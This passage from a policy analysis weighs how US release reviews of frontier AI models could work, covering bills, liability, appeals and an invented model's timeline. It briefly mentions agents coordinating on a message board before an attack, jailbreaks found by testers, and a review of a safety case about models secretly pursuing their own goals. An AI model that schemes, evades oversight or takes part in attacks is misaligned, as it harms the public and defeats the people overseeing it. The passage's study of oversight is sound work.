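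In the autumn, none of these proposals looked close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that their own talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

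Also on 29 September, Warner sought the Senate's unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

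### Knowledge, harm, abuse and speed

Developers know the most about their models, but they don't always act on what they know. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The government has classified information about threats, but it also has trouble using what it knows. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, the department's own testers considered the safeguards very strong. Whoever has the power to stop a release should have to obtain a written technical finding first, but doesn't need to be a technical expert.

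The FRONTIER Act only weakly ties the secretary's decisions to technical advice. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for doing so, so a secretary who published none could skip it. The bill also creates an under secretary for AI security, but the secretary appoints this official and can overrule their advice.

One reason not to leave the decision to the company or an industry-funded body is that the company earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a cyberattack or biological weapon would fall on people outside it. The public also suffers if officials wrongly block a model, but less visibly. A hospital that was hacked because it lacked a better defensive tool will rarely know that a government delay was the cause. Officials may therefore block too much, since people will blame them for a disaster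 but seldom for a delay. But they might block too little under a president who wants faster growth.

The government could use a power to stop releases for political ends, by holding back the model of a company that had criticised the president or by sparing a donor's. Written reasons, deadlines and courts give some protection against unfair blocks. They do much less about favouritism, because the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act provides no way to challenge a secretary who decides not to act. Reports from licensed verifiers would help if Congress received them directly, because it would then know when the secretary had ignored a warning.

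The power to stop a release is more likely to be abused for commercial gain if an industry body holds it. Established developers could write standards that suit their own methods or delay the review of a newcomer's model. Companies can also capture a government agency, but the agency doesn't depend on them for its existence.

Whether a fast emergency power is enough depends on the type of model. The developer of a closed model can withdraw access within hours, so an emergency order can still prevent most of the harm after release. In June, the government acted within a day of the warning from Amazon's chief executive. For an open-weight model, an emergency order after release is nearly useless. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer and those who act together with it, not unrelated people who have already downloaded a copy.

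A short emergency power to stop a release therefore looks adequate for most closed models, provided the government gives its reasons and the decision can be challenged in court sooner than the FRONTIER Act allows. A power to refuse release in advance is easier to defend for the few open-weight models that would make a new and serious danger permanently available. In both cases, Congress should be able to question the official who decides, and that official should need evidence from people who have tested the model.

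### Courts and liability

Courts could also stop a release without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

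A judge doesn't answer to the White House or to the companies' investors, and a lawsuit can force companies to hand over internal documents. But under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. The executives' warnings are evidence that they take the danger seriously, but not that building the models is unlawful. A judge would also have to decide which models to stop and for how long, without technical staff to help. A court seems much better placed to review an order about one model than to set the pace of a whole industry.

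Liability works less directly. If companies expect to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to hold back a dangerous one. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and benefit its customers by another $1 billion, but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, more than the $3 billion of benefits, so the release is a bad idea. If the company could pay at most $50 billion, its expected loss would be only $0.5 billion, so it would still gain by going ahead. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though insurers may not want to cover losses on that scale.

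Federal law could strengthen or weaken liability. OpenAI argues that companies should remain accountable for severe harm and opposes blanket protection from lawsuits. The November framework for resident examiners warns that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies, even from claims about risks they should have foreseen. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed verifiers immunity except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would also remove one reason to do the work carefully. The bill would leave states free to enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so suits like the one in San Francisco could probably continue if it passed.

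## How could the reviews be joined in one release procedure?

Company tests, outside checks and government reviews could share one timetable and one set of evidence. Most parts of such a procedure already exist somewhere, but few rules connect them. The most important missing rules concern who can stop a release and what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline.

### Published plans

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is one of the fullest published plans for combining the reviews. It came out on 10 June, two days before the export controls on the company's own models. Under the plan, developers would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Khan compares this to the way the FAA tests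 aircraft.

To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might act only if a required report is missing, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. The condition about time and access would give companies a strong reason, which they lack today, to hand over models early. But the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, so a classified NSA finding might not give it grounds to act, at least until a government body took over the evaluator's job.

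*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes a larger role for the government. Officials would set minimum safety standards, and government examiners would check both whether a company follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might later take over much of the first check, but never the second. The plan covers internal use as well as public release, and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

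*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting that gives defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. The memo also points out that the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on emergency orders, does not require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

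Two older proposals take opposing positions on the government's role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate", where regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or training before they authorise a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) prefers certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Anthropic opposes such a trade and argues that following federal rules should not give a company immunity.

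### Eight steps

A combined procedure for the most capable closed models could have the eight steps below. In this version, the government may object to a release, but the company doesn't need its approval. The numbered days start when government testers have both the model and a complete file of evidence, much as the clock in a merger review starts with a complete filing.

| Step | Who supplies evidence | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Who hears an appeal |
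|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice and check before internal use | The team that trained the model | Company staff who did not build it | 2 days | No internal use | Board committee |
| 2. Company tests and classification | Company testers | Company's safety lead; CAISI can demand a full review | 14 days | Full review | Commerce Department hearing officer |
| 3. Outside check of the safety case | Company, which must give an evaluator access | Evaluator reports on the evidence but cannot block | Day 14 | A government assessor takes over | CAISI, on disputes about access |
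| 4. Government tests | CAISI, the NSA and the company | Commerce secretary, after a written technical finding | Day 14 for capabilities, day 30 for safeguards | Company may go ahead | Federal court |
| 5. Company's decision | Everyone above, through the shared file | Chief executive; board committee can stop it | 2 working days, before partner access and again before general release | No release | Full board |
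| 6. Trusted partners | Partners, on how they meet published criteria | Company and government together | Day 16 | Partners that meet the criteria get access | Hearing officer |
| 7. General release | Partners' reports and safeguard tests | Company, if no objection is in force | After day 30 | Company chooses a later date | Federal court, if the government objected |
| 8. Monitoring, new review and recall | Company logs, users and incident reports | Company at once, or commerce secretary by emergency order | 72 hours for the government to go to court | Emergency order lapses | Federal court |

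Several of these steps already exist. Anthropic has run a 24-hour check before internal use, companies classify their own models, and CAISI and AISI test models before release. Under the executive order, companies and officials choose trusted partners together. OpenAI's safety committee can, at least formally, halt a release.

Other parts are only proposals. The outside evaluator comes from Anthropic's plan, the 72-hour limit from ARI's, and the commerce secretary's role from the FRONTIER Act. The split government window, the extension of the committee's veto to every company and most of the deadlines are inferences from the evidence about how reviews work and fail, and nobody has tried them together.

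Step 1 needs a trigger that companies can recognise. In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government about a review or which models it covered, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said officials were more or less trusting developers to recognise when they had made a new frontier model. Training compute would be a better first screen. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and ARI proposes 10<sup>26</sup>, each combined with a test of the company's size or spending. The lower threshold seems safer, since the notice takes only an hour to write and step 2 can quickly exempt harmless models from the rest of the procedure.

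In step 2, the NSA could set the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and CAISI could measure whether a model has crossed it. This would address the Federation of American Scientists' objection that one director now does both. The NSA would still contribute to step 4. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists government resources that no company can copy, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computers. Government testers should spend most of their limited time on work that needs these resources, and check only a sample of the company's ordinary tests.

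The government window has two parts because giving partners access carries different risks from releasing the model to the public. Vetted partners often get a version with fewer safeguards, so the risk depends on what the model can do and whether they can keep it secure. The risk of public release depends much more on the safeguards. Partners can therefore start defensive work after the capability tests, while other testers try to break the safeguards. The executive order, by contrast, puts the whole review before partner access.

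Companies already have something like step 5. Under Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), testers report a dangerous result to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then make a "go/no-go decision". A board committee would add people who don't run the product. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House accord aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Those committees will review compliance with the accord, but the published commitments don't give them the power to stop a launch.

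### Who pays for a missed deadline?

In the table, the party that causes a delay usually bears the consequences. The release waits if the board committee doesn't meet, because the company can make sure its own directors turn up. But if CAISI runs out of time, the release may go ahead, because the company can't hire more federal testers.

As under OpenAI's plan, companies may then benefit from a slow agency, but two measures would reduce this incentive. The company would have to state publicly that the government had not finished its review, which large customers such as banks would notice. Congress could also give CAISI enough money to finish. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and recommends at least $100 million. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 12 full reviews a year, it would have $1.25 million for each now and about $8.3 million with a budget of $100 million. A new agency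 would start with less. One LessWrong post is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, and an office without staff could not meet a legal deadline.

The rule should be reversed for an open-weight model that is more dangerous than anything people can already download. If the government's review is late, the company should not release the weights.

### Appeals

The two most detailed sets of appeal rules differ on how quickly a judge gets involved. Under the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company can ask the commerce secretary to lift an order at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts when the first expires. But the company must obey while it sues, unless the court decides otherwise, and the judge can overturn a final order only on narrow grounds,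 such as that it was arbitrary. ARI would have a court review the evidence much sooner. Its emergency orders would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a judge to extend them. The judge should uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI's rule is better for models already in use, because customers lose a working product as soon as the order arrives. An objection before release does less damage, so the government could have 14 days to go to court instead of three. The objection would then stay in force for up to 30 more days while the judge decides. ARI's plan also ends an order if the court takes too long, but doesn't set a number of days.

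Orders don't have to cover a whole model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or suspend a model only while a named safeguard is missing. With that power, officials in June could have asked Anthropic to block more hacking requests in Fable 5 and kept the model online for other uses.

ARI also suggests that when people dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment should halt until they settle it. That seems too broad, because an official could stop a company's work simply by continuing to disagree. In the procedure above, only general release waits, and only until the court's deadline.

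### One file of evidence

Every step depends on the same basic facts about the model, so the company could keep them in one file with the safety case at its centre. The safety case would state what the model can do, how it could cause serious harm, which safeguards prevent this and what evidence supports each claim. The file would also need:

- an identifier for the exact version of the model in each test
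- the tools, budget and number of attempts behind each score
- the result that would stop the release, agreed before testing starts
- objections from staff, evaluators and governments, with the company's replies
- a log of later changes, with the triggers for a new review

Different readers would see different parts of the file. The public version could follow the standard Anthropic suggests for risk reports, that an outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Regulators would also see trade secrets, and officials with security clearance would get a classified annex. The European AI Office, California and AISI could each take what they need from the file, so the company would not have to write a separate account for each.

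A safety case is useful only if someone relies on it to make a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly pursue their own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in its release decision for Gemini 2.5 or had written it as research. The file should therefore name the decision it supports and the person who will make it.

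*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that it is also uncertain whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Other industries developed them for systems such as nuclear plants, which stay much the same for decades. A long document about an AI model could be out of date before anyone finished checking it. A short case that links to test records, and that staff update whenever the model changes, is more likely to stay current.

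Sharing the file would also make failed tests more informative. Suppose four testers each run the same attack 12 times and the model always fails. Each tester alone can rule out only success rates above about 22%, with 95% confidence. By pooling their 48 failures, they can rule out rates above about 6% with no extra testing, provided they all tested the same version in the same way. But a flaw in the shared test, like AISI's misconfigured router, would affect all 48 runs, so at least one tester should use a different method.

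### If the government may only advise, or must approve

The government's power changes steps 4, 6 and 7 of the procedure. The company's own steps stay the same.

| | May only advise | May object | Must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on general release | Company | Company, unless the government objects | Government, after the company has agreed |
| If day 30 passes in silence | Company may release | Company may release | Model stays unreleased |
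| If testers find a serious weakness | Company may release, but publishes its reply | Release waits for a repair or a ruling | Release waits for a repair and an approval |
| Who must prove the case | Nobody | Government | Company |
| Who hears an appeal | Nobody, as there is no order to challenge | Court, when the government asks to extend its objection | Court, when the company challenges a refusal |
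| New US law needed | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies and agencies could start the advisory version now. As in OpenAI's plan, companies would publish the findings and their replies but could still release the model.

According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This falls between advice and objection, because a company would have to produce evidence, but only when asked. With a shared file, it could answer such a request in a day.

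For closed models, the power to object looks like the best of the three. It would let the government stop a dangerous release without making every launch depend on an agency that may be short of staff. Approval makes sense for the rare open-weight model that would add a new danger. For such a model, publishing the weights would count as general release, and the developer could offer it as an online service while waiting for approval.

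### One invented model, two outcomes

Suppose a company finishes training a closed model called Alder at the end of January 2027. The government may object to its release. Alder's safeguards hold in the first version of this example and fail in the second.

| Date in 2027 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Company notifies CAISI; staff check monitoring and network limits | Same |
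| 3 February | Internal use and company tests begin | Same |
| 17 February | Company classifies Alder as dangerous for hacking and shares the file; outside tests begin | Same |
| 3 March | Capability findings and evaluator's report arrive | Same |
| 5 March | Board committee agrees; trusted partners get Alder | Same |
| 10 March | Safeguard tests continue | CAISI finds a jailbreak |
| 12 March | No problems found | Government objects in writing |
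| 19 March | Day 30 passes without an objection | Company is still working on a repair |
| 23 March | General release | No release |
| 24 March | Monitoring | Company submits a new filter |
| 31 March | Monitoring | CAISI finishes its retest and the government withdraws its objection |
| 5 April | Monitoring | General release |

In the successful version, partners get Alder 30 days after internal use begins. Anthropic's partners waited 42 days for Mythos Preview, so a company that planned ahead might not lose time at this stage. The public gets Alder 18 days after the partners.

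In the second version, the file already contained a rule that a jailbreak would stop the release if it gave expert-level help with several kinds of attack and worked within 10 tries. CAISI's jailbreak clearly meets that test, so nobody argues about whether it matters. Under the executive order alone, the company could still release Alder on 23 March.

The repair delays general release by 13 days. The company changed only a filter, which is a separate program, so Alder's abilities are the same and testers don't have to repeat the capability tests. If the company had retrained Alder, they would have had to repeat at least a sample of them. The partners keep their access during the delay because they never relied on that filter.

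The company might instead reject the finding. The government would then have until 26 March to go to court, and the judge would have until 25 April to rule. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable for provisional orders, a judge might not even start considering the evidence until after 21 April.

These dates depend on running tests in parallel. Capability tests use a version without safeguards, so they don't have to wait for the filters. Testers can study hacking and biology at the same time if they have enough computers and staff. The evaluator can check the safety case while AISI runs its tests, if the US government allows this. Company tests (14 days), the safety case (14), government capability tests (14), safeguard tests (16) and AISI's tests (14) would take 72 days if done one after another, compared with 44 in parallel.

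A few steps have to wait for others. Safeguard tests need the finished filters, and partners should not get the model before someone has measured what it can do. The company can draft its reports for the public and the European Union early but can't finish them until it has made the last repair.

### What waiting costs

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), the frontier grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/110</sup> in *d* days. The table compares this growth with the gains for testers and the losses for defenders.

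| | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the leading models' time horizons | 9% | 21% | 77% |
| Highest success rate testers can't rule out if every run fails | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Days left for testing if a repair takes 18 days | None | 12 | 72 |
| Serious software flaws that defenders find later | 2,500 | 5,400 | 16,000 |
| Share of a three-month lead over open-weight models | 15% | 33% | Nearly all |

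The second row assumes that testers finish 12 runs every two days, about the speed of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range. Extending the wait from 14 days to 30 rules out another 1.8 percentage points, while a further 60 days rules out only 1.1 more. Testers could use those 60 days to build better tests, but they can also do that between releases.

The stronger argument for a 30-day review is that it leaves time for repairs. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days while the company trained a new filter and negotiated with officials. Testers could find a similar problem in a 14-day review, but the review would end before it was fixed. A 30-day review would leave them 12 days to find the problem and check the repair, which is tight but possible.

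The figures for software flaws are based on defenders finding about 180 a day, as Project Glasswing's first partners did, but a new model might find more or fewer. In the Alder example, partners wait 16 days after outside testing starts, so defenders find about 2,900 flaws later than they otherwise would. Waiting a full 30 days before partner access would delay the discovery of almost twice as many, which is the main argument for splitting the window.

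A delay does the most harm if attackers get a similar model in the meantime. Open-weight developers are now about three months behind. If they keep working while an American model is under review, a 30-day wait before partner access uses up a third of the time defenders have to prepare, and a 90-day wait uses up nearly all of it. The loss may be smaller because some open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models and would have to wait for those too. Open-weight models also seem to be more than three months behind in hacking ability.

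The 21% figure overstates the effect of a review, because a company can keep training its next model while the review takes place. Each public model would be about a month older than it would be without a review, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A competitor that skipped the review would keep a one-month advantage, so a compulsory procedure would be fairer to careful companies than a voluntary one.

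An example with invented amounts shows why a full review makes sense for a small number of very capable models and not for the rest. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion to its developer and customers over a life of six months, so a month's delay for review costs $0.5 billion. If the worst plausible accident would cause $500 billion of harm, the review has to lower the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points to justify the delay. If the harm would be $5 billion, the review has to lower the chance by 10 points, which few reviews could do.

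### A short route for low-risk models

Most new models are cheaper, faster or slightly better versions of models already on sale. Their developers could give notice, run their own tests and file a short comparison with a model that has passed a full review. If CAISI didn't ask for more within three working days, the developer could release the model. The outside check, the 30-day window and the partner stage would not apply.

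Existing rules and proposals already use this idea. METR's 2025 template for a safety framework, which draws mainly on the European code of practice, has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". Anthropic would require a system card only if a model is materially more capable in a dangerous field than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The secret US framework may have a similar effect, since sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) say it will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

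Suppose developers release 10 models in a year and only two are clearly more dangerous than their predecessors. Reviewing all 10 for 30 days each would take 300 days. Reviewing the two more dangerous models for 30 days each and the other eight for three days each would take 84 days, or 72% less. CAISI could spend the time it saved on the two more dangerous models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, how closely a company is checked depends mostly on its size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, large developers would need a certificate that they follow their chosen framework, while only very large ones would have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices are good enough. Size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but a poor guide to what its model can do. A small company's first frontier model should go through the full review because the company has no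 reviewed model to compare it with, but a very large company's tenth minor update should not.

Companies will be tempted to call a risky model low-risk. CAISI could discourage this by picking perhaps one in five short filings at random and repeating the most important test. If the result clearly differed from the company's, the company would lose the short route for its next few models. That would hurt a company that releases every month much more than one 30-day review would.
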